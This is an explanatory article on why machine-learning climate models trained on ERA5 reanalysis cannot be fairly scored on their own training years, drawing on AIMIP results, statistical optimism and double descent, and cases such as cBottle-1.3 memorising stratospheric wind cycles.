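# Why machine-learning climate models cannot be tested on the observations that trained them, and which held-out tests exist

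## How climate models learn from observations, and how they are scored

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, and often the ocean, ice and land, over years to centuries. People use it to study averages, extremes and trends, not the weather on a given day. Most climate models solve physical equations. A learned climate model is a model of the atmosphere or climate that consists wholly or partly of a neural network fitted to data. Since about 2024, several research groups have had learned models that can simulate decades stably. According to *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026), these models can need as little as a thousandth of the computation of a conventional model.

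Research groups fitted neural networks to the weather of 1979 to 2014 and then used them to simulate the atmosphere from 1979 onwards. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the networks came closer to the recorded average climate than GFDL-CM4, a conventional model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. But the GFDL-CM4 run stops in 2014, so the comparison covers only years that the groups had used for fitting. The paper also notes that nobody had tuned GFDL-CM4 directly against that record. A network could get the same score by capturing how the atmosphere works or by absorbing the statistics of those 36 years.

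### Reanalysis and ERA5

A neural network needs a value for every variable at every grid point and time step, but stations, ships, balloons and satellites cover the globe unevenly. Weather centres fill the gaps by combining past observations with a weather model to produce a reanalysis, which is a gridded history of the atmosphere. Most machine-learning climate models depend on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that begins in 1940.

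ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis describes a repeating cycle. Starting from an estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, the weather model makes a short forecast. The centre compares the forecast with the observations from the same hours and corrects it towards them. The corrected state, known as the analysis, is the starting point for the next short forecast. For one temperature at one place, the correction reduces to a weighted average:

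analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = F² / (F² + O²)

Here F is the typical error of the forecast and O is the typical error of the observation. If the forecast is 12 °C, the thermometer reads 10 °C and both are equally uncertain, K is one half and the analysis is 11 °C. If there is no observation, the analysis is the same as the forecast. ERA5 applies the same idea to the whole atmosphere at once, in twelve-hour windows. It also estimates how errors at different places are correlated, so that one observation can correct the forecast at nearby places too.

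ECMWF uses a single version of the model and the method for the entire period. For ERA5, this is the version that produced the centre's daily forecasts during much of 2016. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025), which describes a network trained and evaluated on ERA5, contrasts this consistency with the analyses used for daily forecasts, where the model changes with every upgrade. A network trained on those analyses would have to learn from a record whose characteristics change every year or so.

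Developers settled on ERA5 because it has hourly values on a 31-kilometre grid at 137 levels, runs to within five days of the present, is free and now comes in a format ready for training. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), it has been used to train most of the AI weather models currently available. Its completeness also makes it the most convenient data set to score a model against, since any simulated field has a counterpart in ERA5 at the same place and time. As a result, ERA5 came to be used for both training and scoring.

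ERA5 also contains errors, which Hans Hersbach of ECMWF lists in the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*. Only surface observations, mostly from the northern hemisphere, constrain the early 1940s, and satellites contribute in large numbers only from the end of the 1970s. Where observations are sparse, ERA5 relies mostly on its weather model, and changes in the observing network can produce false trends. Over Arctic sea ice in winter, ERA5's surface temperature is about 5 K too warm. A neural network that reproduced this error would score better against ERA5 than one that predicted the correct temperature. ECMWF is working on a successor, ERA6, but in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect the first data, covering 2007 onwards, only towards the end of 2027.

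### Kinds of climate model

A physics-based model, such as GFDL-CM4, solves equations of motion, energy and moisture on a grid. It represents processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds, with approximate formulas that have some adjustable parameters. A hybrid model keeps part of this physics-based approach and replaces the rest with a neural network. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, solves equations for the large-scale flow of air and uses a network to calculate the effects of processes smaller than a grid cell. Many learned climate models don't use these equations at all.

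Models also differ in what they learn from, even when they share a design. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) defines an emulator as a model that learns to imitate a single physics-based model. Other networks learn from reanalysis. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), exists in both forms, with one version trained on the ERA5 reanalysis and another on the output of SHiELD, a physics-based model. The field uses the term "emulator" more loosely, and *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to networks trained on ERA5.

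The training data determine which tests are possible. Developers of an emulator trained on a climate model can rerun that parent model under new conditions and check whether the emulator matches it. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, point out that passing this test shows agreement with the parent model, which may itself be wrong about the Earth. A network trained on ERA5 is meant to represent the Earth itself, but developers can't test it this way because they can't rerun the Earth under new conditions.

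### Training, validation and test data

Most learned climate models work by small steps. Given the state of the atmosphere x at time t, and sometimes an earlier state as well, the network predicts the change over the next few hours:

predicted x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …; θ)

θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. Training searches for values of θ that make the predictions match ERA5 as closely as possible, typically by minimising the average squared difference over all variables, grid cells and starting times. To simulate a climate, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input. A 46-year run at six-hour steps repeats this more than 67,000 times.

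Developers normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit θ to the training data, then use the validation data to choose among versions of the model, such as networks of different sizes or the same network at different stages of training. They should use the test data only once, at the end, to score the version they have chosen. Validation data cannot also serve as test data, because the best of many versions scores well partly by luck on those particular years.

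Papers differ in how they use the labels "test" and "validation". *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which presents a weather-forecasting network, divides ERA5 into training data from 1980 to 2016, "test" data from 2017 and "validation" data from 2018 to 2021, reversing the usual meaning of the last two labels. The position of the test years matters more than their label, as shown by the splits Baxter and colleagues give for two widely studied models. Developers trained an earlier NeuralGCM on data from 1979 to 2017, validated it on 2018 and left 2019 to 2023 for testing, so the test years all come after the training years. They trained ACE2-ERA5 on 1940 to 1995, 2011 to 2019 and 2021 to 2022, validated it on 1996 to 2000 and tested it on 2001 to 2010. Because that test decade has training years on either side, reproducing it in a steadily warming climate means filling a gap, which is easier than continuing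 past the end of the record.

### Scoring a forecast and scoring a climate

A weather forecast starts from the observed state of the atmosphere. Forecasters can measure its error a few days later and repeat the test many times. *FourCastNet 3* holds out four years, or 1,461 days, so starting a forecast twice a day would give 2,922 cases for each forecast length. Neighbouring cases overlap, so they are not fully independent, but a few storms predicted well by luck cannot determine the overall score.

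A climate simulation does not allow such repeated tests. After about two weeks it no longer follows the actual sequence of storms, and it isn't expected to. Scientists instead compare long-run statistics, such as the average temperature of each place, the size of its day-to-day swings, and the trend over several decades. Henn and colleagues, for example, average a variable over all the years at each grid point, subtract the ERA5 average, and take the root mean square of the differences over the globe, weighting each point by the area it represents. The calculation uses tens of thousands of grid points, but they all belong to one 36-year history, with one warming trend and a handful of El Niño events, the episodes every few years when the tropical Pacific turns unusually warm. Ullrich and colleagues noted in 2024 that observations cover only one possible course of the weather, and that excluding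 a network's training data from its tests leaves even less to compare with.

Comparing a network's simulation with observations from its training years still has some value, because developers train the network on a different task from the one they score. Training usually rewards accuracy over hours or days, while the climate score concerns decades. Beucler and colleagues stress that a smaller short-range error does not guarantee a smaller error in the simulated climate. A network can predict six hours ahead very well and still drift over thousands of steps. Baxter and colleagues therefore call the comparison over 1979 to 2014 "in-sample", meaning that it uses the training years, but not trivial. A network that fails it has a real defect, but passing shows only that the network can run stably and return to the statistics of the years it learned from. It does not show that the network would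 respond correctly to a different climate.

Whether it would do so is a question about forcing. A forcing is an outside influence that drives a simulation, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide. The part of a climate change that a forcing causes is the forced response. Everything that fluctuates without any change in forcing, from passing storms to slow swings lasting decades, is internal variability. If a modeller runs the same model several times with the same forcing and slightly different starting states, the result of run number i can be written as

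yᵢ(t) = R(t) + vᵢ(t)

where R is the forced response, common to all runs, and v is internal variability, different in each. Averaging over N independent runs leaves R untouched and shrinks the typical size of the fluctuations by a factor of √N. Five runs reduce it to about 45 per cent of its original size, and a hundred runs to 10 per cent.

The real atmosphere provides only one run, so N is 1. ERA5 contains the sum of R and v for that run, and more detail cannot separate them. The record also cannot separate one forcing from another, because carbon dioxide, other greenhouse gases and ocean temperature all rose over the same decades. Beucler and colleagues conclude that networks trained on observations alone may learn correlations that hold in the historical record but fail in a climate where the forcings vary independently.

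What counts as forcing depends on the experiment. In a model that simulates both the ocean and the atmosphere, El Niño is internal variability. Many experiments simulate only the atmosphere and take sea surface temperature (SST) and sea ice from observations. In such a prescribed-ocean, or AMIP, run, SST is a forcing, and each El Niño occurs on its historical date because the observed SST includes it.

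### The AIMIP protocol

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) runs machine-learning climate models under a shared protocol. Nikolay Koldunov of the Alfred Wegener Institute and Christian Lessig of ECMWF proposed it in late 2024. They based it on the prescribed-ocean comparisons that physics-based modellers have held since 1989. Six groups submitted eight models to its first phase.

| Model | Group | How it produces an atmosphere |
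|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Ai2 | Network, six-hour steps |
| ArchesWeather | ArchesWeather group | Network trained on daily averages, one prediction per step |
| ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather group | Adds randomly drawn corrections to ArchesWeather's predictions |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Draws snapshots of the weather to suit a given SST, without stepping through time |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Network, six-hour steps, with its own simulated ocean replaced by observed SST |
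| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Network, one-month steps |
| NeuralGCM | Google Research | Hybrid, on a grid of 2.8 degrees |
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | The same hybrid, with output refined to 1 degree |

The eight entries amount to roughly six independent designs, since ArchesWeatherGen builds on ArchesWeather and the two NeuralGCM versions share one simulated atmosphere.

In *AIMIP Phase 1 Specification*, Bretherton (2025) allows groups to use ERA5 from 1979 to 2014 for training and for choosing among model versions, but reserves 2015 to 2024 "for testing only". The training period starts in 1979 because satellite data became plentiful around then. Each group decides how to split those 36 years between training and validation. Ai2 trained on 1979 to 2008 and validated on 2009 to 2014, whereas the Maryland group validated on the earliest six years. Anyone can download ERA5 for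 the test decade, so compliance depends on trust, and Bretherton asks participants not to game the rule. DLESyM's developers openly departed from it by submitting an existing version trained on data from 1983 to mid-2016, which includes the first year and a half of the test period.

Each simulation runs from 1 October 1978 to the end of 2024, with the first three months discarded to let the model settle. The model receives observed monthly SST and sea ice from ERA5, along with the seasonal cycle of sunlight, even in the test decade of 2015 to 2024. A run through that decade is not a forecast, because the observed SST already includes much of the warming and every El Niño. The model has to simulate the atmosphere above the ocean and the conditions over land. The organisers score the output against ERA5, mainly for consistency with the training, and acknowledge that observations poorly constrain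 some ERA5 variables, including rainfall.

The standard runs give the models no information about carbon dioxide, although physics-based models normally receive it. Carbon dioxide rose steadily through the training years, so each level corresponds to a date. Henn and colleagues explain that a network can use it as a clock and learn when particular events happened, such as the major El Niños. Bretherton adds that at Ai2 this kind of input could improve simulations of the training period and worsen those outside it. But sea surface temperature (SST) rose along with carbon dioxide, so a network trained without carbon dioxide data may attribute to the ocean effects that the gas produced directly.

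Every group supplies five runs, which may differ in their starting date, in the random numbers used during the run, or in another way the group chooses. Henn and colleagues consider five runs enough for a rough view of internal variability, but caution that a reliable estimate of the forced response may take more. The protocol also includes optional runs with SST raised everywhere by 2 K or 4 K and sea ice unchanged. No observations exist for these conditions, so the organisers can only compare the results with those from physics-based models.

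Physics-based models are also the natural benchmark for the standard runs, but their archived prescribed-ocean runs do not consistently extend past 2014. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) therefore focuses on 1979 to 2014 when comparing the two kinds of model, and can examine 2015 to 2024 only for the machine-learning models.

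## Why a close fit to the training data overstates skill

Scoring a model on the years that trained it uses the same data to fit the model and to check it. Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, explained why this makes a model look better than it is. Fitting moves the model's predictions towards the observed values, so those values are no longer a fair sample of what the model will face. Optimism is the statistical term for the expected amount by which the error on the training data understates the error on new data.

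Efron's example was an American football player's record of 100 field-goal attempts. A rule with two adjustable numbers predicted from the distance whether each kick would succeed, and got 31 wrong. Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.31 was too optimistic by only 0.012. Refitting the rule to a random 20 of the kicks raised the estimated optimism to 0.066. Optimism can therefore be trivial when there are many observations for each adjustable number, and it grows as the number of observations falls.

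### How a model absorbs noise

Suppose a model predicts the mean temperature of each of n years. The observed value for year i is

yᵢ = mᵢ + eᵢ

where mᵢ is the part that the model's inputs determine and eᵢ is noise, with an average of zero and a variance (average squared size) of s². In a prescribed-ocean run, mᵢ is roughly the forced response to that year's SST and eᵢ is internal variability. If the same year could happen again with the same ocean and different weather, it would give a fresh outcome, y*ᵢ = mᵢ + e*ᵢ. The model's prediction ŷᵢ, which came from fitting the original values, would stay the same.

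Writing E for the average over many imagined repetitions of the record, the expected squared error on the fresh outcome is

E(y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = s² + E(mᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

The term s² is noise that no model could predict, and the other term is the model's own error. The new noise had no influence on the fit, so there is nothing else to add. On the original outcome there is:

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = s² + E(mᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

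The covariance, Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), measures how strongly the fitted value moves with its own target. If a year happened to be warm by chance, the fitting procedure pulled ŷᵢ upwards as well, and the two ended up closer together than they deserved to be. Subtracting one equation from the other and averaging over all n years gives

expected error on fresh outcomes = expected training error + (2/n) × [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)]

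The last term is the optimism. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that this result needs no assumption about the type of model. It holds for both a straight line and a neural network.

The simplest possible model predicts the average of all n observations every year. Each observation has a weight of 1/n in that average, so each covariance is s²/n and the n covariances add up to s². For a linear regression with d parameters, the covariances add up to ds², so its optimism is 2ds²/n. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, note that this is exact whether or not the linear model is correct. A wrong model adds the same extra error to both scores.

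The shortcut 2ds²/n requires noise that is unrelated from one year to the next, and slow swings in the climate break that condition. The covariance formula still holds, but the optimism for a fitted average is larger than 2ds²/n.

### A worked example

Consider a regression with 12 parameters fitted to 36 annual means, as many as there are in the AIMIP training period. The noise is 0.1 K, so s² is 0.01 K², and we assume the regression can represent the true relationship. The expected training error is (1 − 12/36) × 0.01 = 0.0067 K², and the optimism is 2 × 12 × 0.01 / 36 = 0.0067 K². The expected error on fresh outcomes is their sum, 0.0133 K², which is twice the expected training error.

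A perfect model, one that predicted every mᵢ exactly, would have an expected error of 0.0100 K² on both the training data and fresh outcomes. The fitted regression therefore has a lower expected error than the perfect model on the training data, but a higher one on fresh outcomes. Similarly, the ranking of most AIMIP networks above GFDL-CM4 may reflect their fit to the training data rather than greater skill.

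Fresh outcomes for the same years are also an easier test than new years, because the inputs haven't changed. For new inputs drawn at random from the same normal distribution, Rosset and Tibshirani derive an additional error of (s²d/n) × (d + 1)/(n − d − 1). In the example this raises the expected error from 0.0133 to 0.0152 K². The cost climbs steeply as parameters are added:

| Parameters fitted to 36 values | Training error (K²) | Fresh outcomes, same inputs (K²) | Fresh outcomes, new inputs (K²) |
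|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0089 | 0.0111 | 0.0113 |
| 12 | 0.0067 | 0.0133 | 0.0152 |
| 24 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 | 0.0318 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.0200 | formula does not apply |

With 36 parameters, the regression passes through every point. Its training error would be zero even if the targets were random numbers, so a training error of zero is no evidence of skill. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) shows that any model that fits its data exactly has an expected error of 2s² on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. The old noise that the model fitted contributes s², and the new noise, which it could not have predicted, contributes another s².

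These figures are averages, and a single record can differ greatly from them. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) fits a curve with five coefficients to 20 simulated points whose noise variance is 2. The training error is 1.99 and the true error at the same inputs is 2.40, a gap of 0.41, whereas the formula gives an average gap of 1.0 for fits of this kind. In one of Efron's simulations, with 20 observations per fit, the true error exceeded the training error in only about 80 per cent of cases. The historical climate is a single record, so even a reliable value for the average gap would not show how far a particular network's training error falls below its true error.

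Counting parameters can also underestimate how much a model fits the noise. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares best subset selection, which searches for the best-fitting combination of variables, with the lasso, which shrinks coefficients as it selects. When both select the same number of variables on average, the training error from the search generally understates the error on new data by far more, because noise affects the choice of variables as well as their coefficients. Similarly, picking the best of many trained networks makes its error look too low on the data used to pick it.

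### Networks that fit their data exactly

Many large neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, contrary to what the table would suggest. Such networks often have far more parameters than training examples. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), citing earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, notes that they can fit the training data even when random labels replace the real ones. As a model grows, its error on new cases can fall, rise to a peak around the size at which it can just fit all the training data, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent.

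Curth argues that this contradicts the older statistics less than it seems to, because the two concern different errors. At the training inputs, every model that fits the data exactly has an expected error of 2s² on fresh outcomes, however many parameters it has. Double descent appears only in the error at new inputs. A network can reproduce the noise in a narrow spike at each training point and follow a smooth curve in between, where a new input usually falls.

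The optimism formula remains true for such a network but is no longer much use. Patil and colleagues show that when a model fits exactly, the covariances always add up to ns², whether the model is smooth or wildly irregular between its training points. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes three possible outcomes of an exact fit, all with zero training error. The fit can be benign, with good predictions almost everywhere; tempered, with predictions that are roughly right but clearly worse because of the fitting; or catastrophic, with predictions that are wrong everywhere except at the training points.

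According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the guarantees of classical theory apply to simple classes of model, or to procedures that give up some fit for simplicity, and these networks meet neither condition. The theory is not refuted, but a developer can't use it to predict performance on new data from a good training score.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that when a model has more parameters than the data can determine, no error bound calculated only from the training set and the fitted model can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. Some bounds may still work well in particular cases, but a developer would need a reason to think that theirs was one of them. Patil and colleagues offer a measure of complexity that distinguishes good exact fits from bad ones, but their method starts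 from an estimate of the error on new data, which is the quantity the developer is trying to find.

Separate test data avoid the problem because they require no theory of the network. If the test values did not influence the fit or the choice of model, their covariance with the predictions is zero by construction. Separate test data are needed even when a learned climate model does not reach zero training error, because nobody can work out the optimism from the training error and the number of parameters.

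A small test can be unreliable too. In the 20-point example, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* also leaves out each point in turn and predicts it from the other 19. The estimated error is 3.59, well above the true 2.40, and a single point accounts for 40 per cent of the estimate.

### No second outcome for the same years

We can't observe a new outcome for the atmosphere of 1997, because that would require a second Earth with the same ocean temperatures and greenhouse gases but different weather. A statistician testing a rule about field goals, by contrast, can wait for next season's kicks.

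Running the network more times doesn't help, because every run uses the same parameters, fitted to the same history. Any chance feature of that history that the network learned affects every run.

Overfitting is a more serious concern in prescribed-ocean runs, because they give the network the SST of its own training years. Curth warns that overfitting still matters when training inputs recur at test time, since smooth behaviour between training points then gives no protection. Baxter and colleagues describe plans to use learned climate models for very large ensembles that would show the range of weather a given ocean could have produced, including rare extremes. These ensembles would need to produce new outcomes from inputs the network was trained on. A network that had memorised the real outcome would repeat it in every run and make the range look too narrow, as cBottle-1.3 does for a cycle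 of stratospheric winds within its training years.

Optimism also covers only part of what people want to know about a climate model, because its definition keeps the inputs the same, and Rosset and Tibshirani's extension draws new inputs from the same distribution. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* warns against treating even a held-out score as an estimate of the error at a particular point outside the observed range. Ullrich and colleagues distinguish Earth system models from weather models by their use in simulating conditions outside that range, under forcings absent from the instrumental record.

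A model can fit the training years closely and still be badly wrong about a different climate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over the training years the ocean warmed by 0.5 K and the land by 1 K, while carbon dioxide rose in proportion to the ocean warming. In model A, all the land warming comes from the ocean, at 2 K for each degree of ocean warming. In model B, half comes from the ocean, at 1 K for each degree, and half comes directly from carbon dioxide. The two models make identical predictions for every training year, and would do so for any other Earth with the same history. If the ocean then warms by another 2 K with carbon dioxide held fixed, A predicts 4 K of extra land warming and B predicts 2 K. At least one of them is badly wrong, and no amount of data from the training years could show which.

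### The quantity fitted and the quantity scored

The regression in the worked example was both fitted to and scored on annual means. Most learned climate models are trained on short time steps but tested over decades, so testing them on the training years is not trivial. Baxter and colleagues add that training minimises an error averaged over the globe, which can hide regional errors.

A rough calculation shows how an error that barely affects the training score can remove much of a simulated warming trend. Suppose a network's typical six-hour temperature error over land is 0.1 K, and it also has a cold bias that grows from zero at the start of the record to 0.01 K per step at the end. This bias adds at most one per cent to the squared error, so training does little to remove it. In a long simulation, however, the bias accumulates from step to step until the atmosphere's tendency to return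 to balance offsets it. If disturbances die away over about ten days, or 40 steps, the land ends up 0.4 K too cold. Land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014, so the bias would remove about two fifths of that warming.

Fitting a model of this kind to six-hour examples does not guarantee that it will match a 30-year trend. A match is still not independent of the training data, because the examples come from every year of the record and the later ones pair a warmer ocean with warmer land. A network can learn that pairing even if it is never scored on the trend.

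Models also differ in how closely their training task resembles the task they are scored on. NeuralGCM's developers trained an earlier version on simulations of between six hours and five days. cBottle-1.3 generates each atmospheric state independently, using the monthly SST and the date, so its training task is already close to the task on which AIMIP scores it. Its agreement with the training years therefore deserves less credit than the same agreement from a model that had to run for tens of thousands of steps.

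### What failing and passing show

The AIMIP models fail some of these tests. Baxter and colleagues found that ACE2.1-ERA5 produced very little warming over land between 1981 and 2014 and that MD-1.5 produced a slight cooling, although the land warmed by almost a degree in the record used to train them. Every AIMIP run also underestimated a pattern of changing summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe. On the study's index of this pattern, ERA5 shows a trend of 3.70 metres per second over 34 years, while 90 per cent of the AIMIP runs lay between −0.91 and 2.22. Physics-based models underestimated the trend by a similar amount, but they had not been trained on ERA5.

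These failures are informative because the test favoured the networks, and developers need to explain them before anyone relies on the models to predict the same changes in future. The exception is where the record is doubtful. ERA5 shows the lower tropical atmosphere drying over this period, but other reanalyses disagree and the early part of the drying may be spurious, so a network that misses that trend may be closer to the truth than its training data.

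Passing a test on the training data is weaker evidence that a model is sound than passing one on withheld data. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often sound models pass than unsound ones. In an invented example, 95 per cent of sound models pass a test on the training years, and so do 80 per cent of unsound ones, because they were fitted to those years. Someone who began at even odds would be 54 per cent confident that a model was sound after it passed, and 20 per cent confident after it failed. If only 30 per cent of unsound models could pass on withheld data, a pass there would raise confidence to 76 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether data used to calibrate a model can also confirm it, but this calculation only requires the pass rates to differ. Several AIMIP models failed, which suggests that the rates do differ somewhat. In the regression with 36 parameters,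 they would not differ, because everything passes.

The size of the problem also depends on the statistic. An average over 36 independent years contains a sixth of the noise of a single year. At a place where annual means vary by about 1 K, a model that exactly reproduced the recorded 36-year average would typically miss the average of another possible history with the same forcing by about 0.24 K. Where a network's error is smaller than GFDL-CM4's by much more than that, fitted noise is unlikely to explain the difference, and the network probably describes the average climate of those years better, at least as ERA5 records it.

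Testing a model on the observations that trained it still exposes defective models, and for long averages under unchanged conditions the score may not be far off. But the score is not a valid measure of how well a network would do on data it has not seen, because nobody can check that from the training years alone. For a warmer ocean or a different level of carbon dioxide, those years don't even provide a rough margin of error.

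## What climate models reproduce from their training years and fail to repeat afterwards

AIMIP's training period ends with 2014, so a network's behavior can be compared during its training years and just after them. For every run of the eight AIMIP entries, Baxter and colleagues calculated trends in temperature, humidity and wind from 1981 to 2014, and compared them with ERA5 and with prescribed-ocean runs of physics-based models. They then followed some of these quantities from 2015 to 2024. For most of the networks, land temperature kept changing at a similar rate after 2014. But the output of NVIDIA's cBottle-1.3 changed abruptly, most clearly in the winds high above the equator.

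### A wind cycle that ends with the training data

About 20 kilometres above the equator, the wind alternates between blowing from the west and blowing from the east. A full cycle of this quasi-biennial oscillation (QBO) takes about 28 months on average. According to Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator*, waves rising from the lower atmosphere drive the cycle, and each new wind direction appears high up and moves down. The wind changes by up to 40 metres per second between the two phases. The atmosphere generates the cycle internally, and sea surface temperature (SST) does not set its timing.

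cBottle-1.3 follows the cycle almost perfectly from 1980 to 2014. In every one of its five runs, the monthly wind has a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation at all. From 2015 to 2024 the correlation is −0.1.

The high correlation is more surprising than the low one, because a model that generated the QBO from physical causes should show no reliable correlation with ERA5 in either period. IPSL-CM6A-LR, a French physics-based model, produces a cycle of about 28 months, but the observed SST does not determine when its winds reverse.

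cBottle-1.3 also has no means of carrying the cycle forward. A model that steps through time passes the present wind on to the next step, so a westerly phase in March can continue into April. cBottle-1.3 has only the monthly SST, the date and the time of day to go on. In four of its five runs, the developers added some continuity by making the random numbers behind successive snapshots resemble each other. But Henn and colleagues report that this resemblance halves every 24 hours, so after a month it has halved 30 times. The fifth run had no such link and matched the winds just as well. Baxter and colleagues conclude that the network retrieves the winds of a training month from that month's SST pattern.

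The 36 training years contain only 432 monthly SST maps, and no two are the same. A large network can therefore memorize which winds occurred with each map. *Climate in a Bottle* (Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the original cBottle, had already described how a network can learn to infer a sample's date from the SST and then use the date to recover the rest of the atmosphere. The maps after 2014 are new, so the network has no memorized winds to match to them.

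cBottle's developers had met the problem in another pattern, the Northern Annular Mode, in which air pressure shifts between the Arctic and the middle latitudes. Two researchers at Ai2 pointed out that an early version of cBottle followed the real history of this pattern with unrealistic precision. cBottle is a diffusion model, trained to remove random noise that the developers have added to real snapshots. It generates a new snapshot by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. In the noisiest stages only the largest patterns are visible, and the record holds few independent examples of those. Brenowitz and colleagues count a few dozen El Niño-type events and a few hundred swings of the annular modes in 40 years. The total training error had concealed the problem because the noisiest stages contribute little to it.

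The developers responded by using less-trained copies of the network for the noisier stages. The copy for the noisiest stage had processed about 512,000 training samples, compared with 9.9 million for the least noisy. This reduced the memorising, but the swings of the Northern Annular Mode became about 20 per cent too small, and the long-term trend was only half as large as observed. Limiting how closely the network fitted the chance features of the record also stopped it from reproducing part of the recorded climate change.

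None of the other AIMIP networks that provide these winds produced a regular QBO in either period. In ACE2.1-ERA5, ArchesWeather and MD-1.5 the equatorial winds varied too little, and in NeuralGCM they varied widely but without a regular period. Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues had found similar faults using 37 runs each of earlier versions of two of these models. No ACE2-ERA5 run had a regular cycle. NeuralGCM's runs tended to settle into lasting easterly or westerly winds, often depending on the initial wind direction.

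Training may do little to improve how models simulate the 28-month wind cycle, because the cycle hardly affects an error measured over six hours. Coarse vertical resolution may add to the problem, since ACE2-ERA5 represents the stratosphere with a single layer. Many physics-based models can't produce the cycle either. These two networks gave the same results in training and test years, so they lack skill but show no sign of memorising. A ranking based on the training years alone would have put cBottle-1.3 far ahead of the other models, although it represents the mechanism behind the wind reversals no better than they do.

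### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP's organisers withheld carbon dioxide from the standard runs out of the same concern, since it rises steadily enough to identify the year. The annual average increases by roughly two parts per million a year, so a value of about 363 means 1997. A network can associate that value with whatever the atmosphere did that year, including chance events. Every value in the test decade is higher than any in the training data, so these associations are useless there.

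Even without carbon dioxide as an input, a network can infer the date from sea surface temperature (SST). The QBO result shows that SST maps can identify the month as well as the year, and organisers cannot withhold SST from a prescribed-ocean run. They can only check whether a network has used SST to infer the date, by comparing how well it reproduces something that SST does not control in the training years and afterwards.

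ACE2.1-ERA5, which does not take carbon dioxide as an input, hardly warms over land, whereas its predecessor ACE2-ERA5, which did, reproduced the observed warming. Henn and colleagues think the missing input is probably why. A test by Baxter and colleagues supports this explanation. When they held carbon dioxide constant in ACE2-ERA5, its land warming disappeared.

The stratosphere cools in most AIMIP networks, although none of their inputs would physically cause it to. In the real atmosphere, extra carbon dioxide makes the stratosphere lose more heat to space, and ozone loss reduces the sunlight it absorbs. The networks were given no data on either gas, but the ocean warmed while the stratosphere cooled, so they can learn to predict the cooling from the ocean warming, which is an example of omitted-variable bias.

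This stratospheric cooling would count as a success in a comparison with ERA5. But in the physics-based models it comes mainly from changes in carbon dioxide and ozone, so the networks may be right only while the ocean and those gases change together. ACE2.1-ERA5, whose stratospheric temperature hardly changes, scores worse on this trend, but its result is closer to what its inputs justify.

### Land temperature in the same model

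Land temperature in cBottle-1.3 behaves differently from the equatorial winds. Baxter and colleagues removed the long-term trend and compared the remaining year-to-year variations with ERA5. The correlation was 0.78 in the training period and 0.87 in the test period. Ten years are too few for the increase to mean much, but the correlation clearly did not collapse. Air temperature over land depends strongly on the surrounding ocean, so the SST of a new year still provides most of the information needed to predict it.

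| cBottle-1.3 compared with ERA5 | Training period | 2015 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of equatorial stratospheric wind | 0.98 | −0.1 |
| Year-to-year correlation of land temperature | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Average error in land temperature | −0.04 K | −0.85 K |

The model's average land temperature was almost exactly right in the training period but 0.85 K too cold in the test decade, an error nearly as large as all the land warming in ERA5 between 1981 and 2014. Correlation does not reveal this error because it is unaffected by a constant offset. Baxter and colleagues describe the model as falling back towards its average climate.

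They suggest that such a model's performance outside its training years may depend on how strongly its inputs determine the quantity it predicts. That fits the contrast between the winds and the yearly variations over land. It does not fully explain the cold bias, because SST also determines much of the level of land temperature. After 2014 the ocean was warmer than in most of the training years, and the network did not extend the relationship far enough. Two other networks, ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5, were also too cold over land in the test decade, by up to 1.1 K. Their trends in the training period had already indicated this problem, whereas those of cBottle-1.3 had not.

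### Trends missing from the training period itself

Many of the networks do not reproduce the trends in their training record, as they would if they had simply stored it. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 K from 1981 to 2014. The middle 90 per cent of AIMIP runs show temperature changes between −0.28 and 1.18 K, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 K for the physics-based models. Leaving out MD-1.5, the one network that cooled, narrows the AIMIP range to between 0.26 and 1.24 K, still more than twice as wide as the physics-based range. The networks learned from the same data and received the same SST, so most of this disagreement must come from how their developers designed and trained them.

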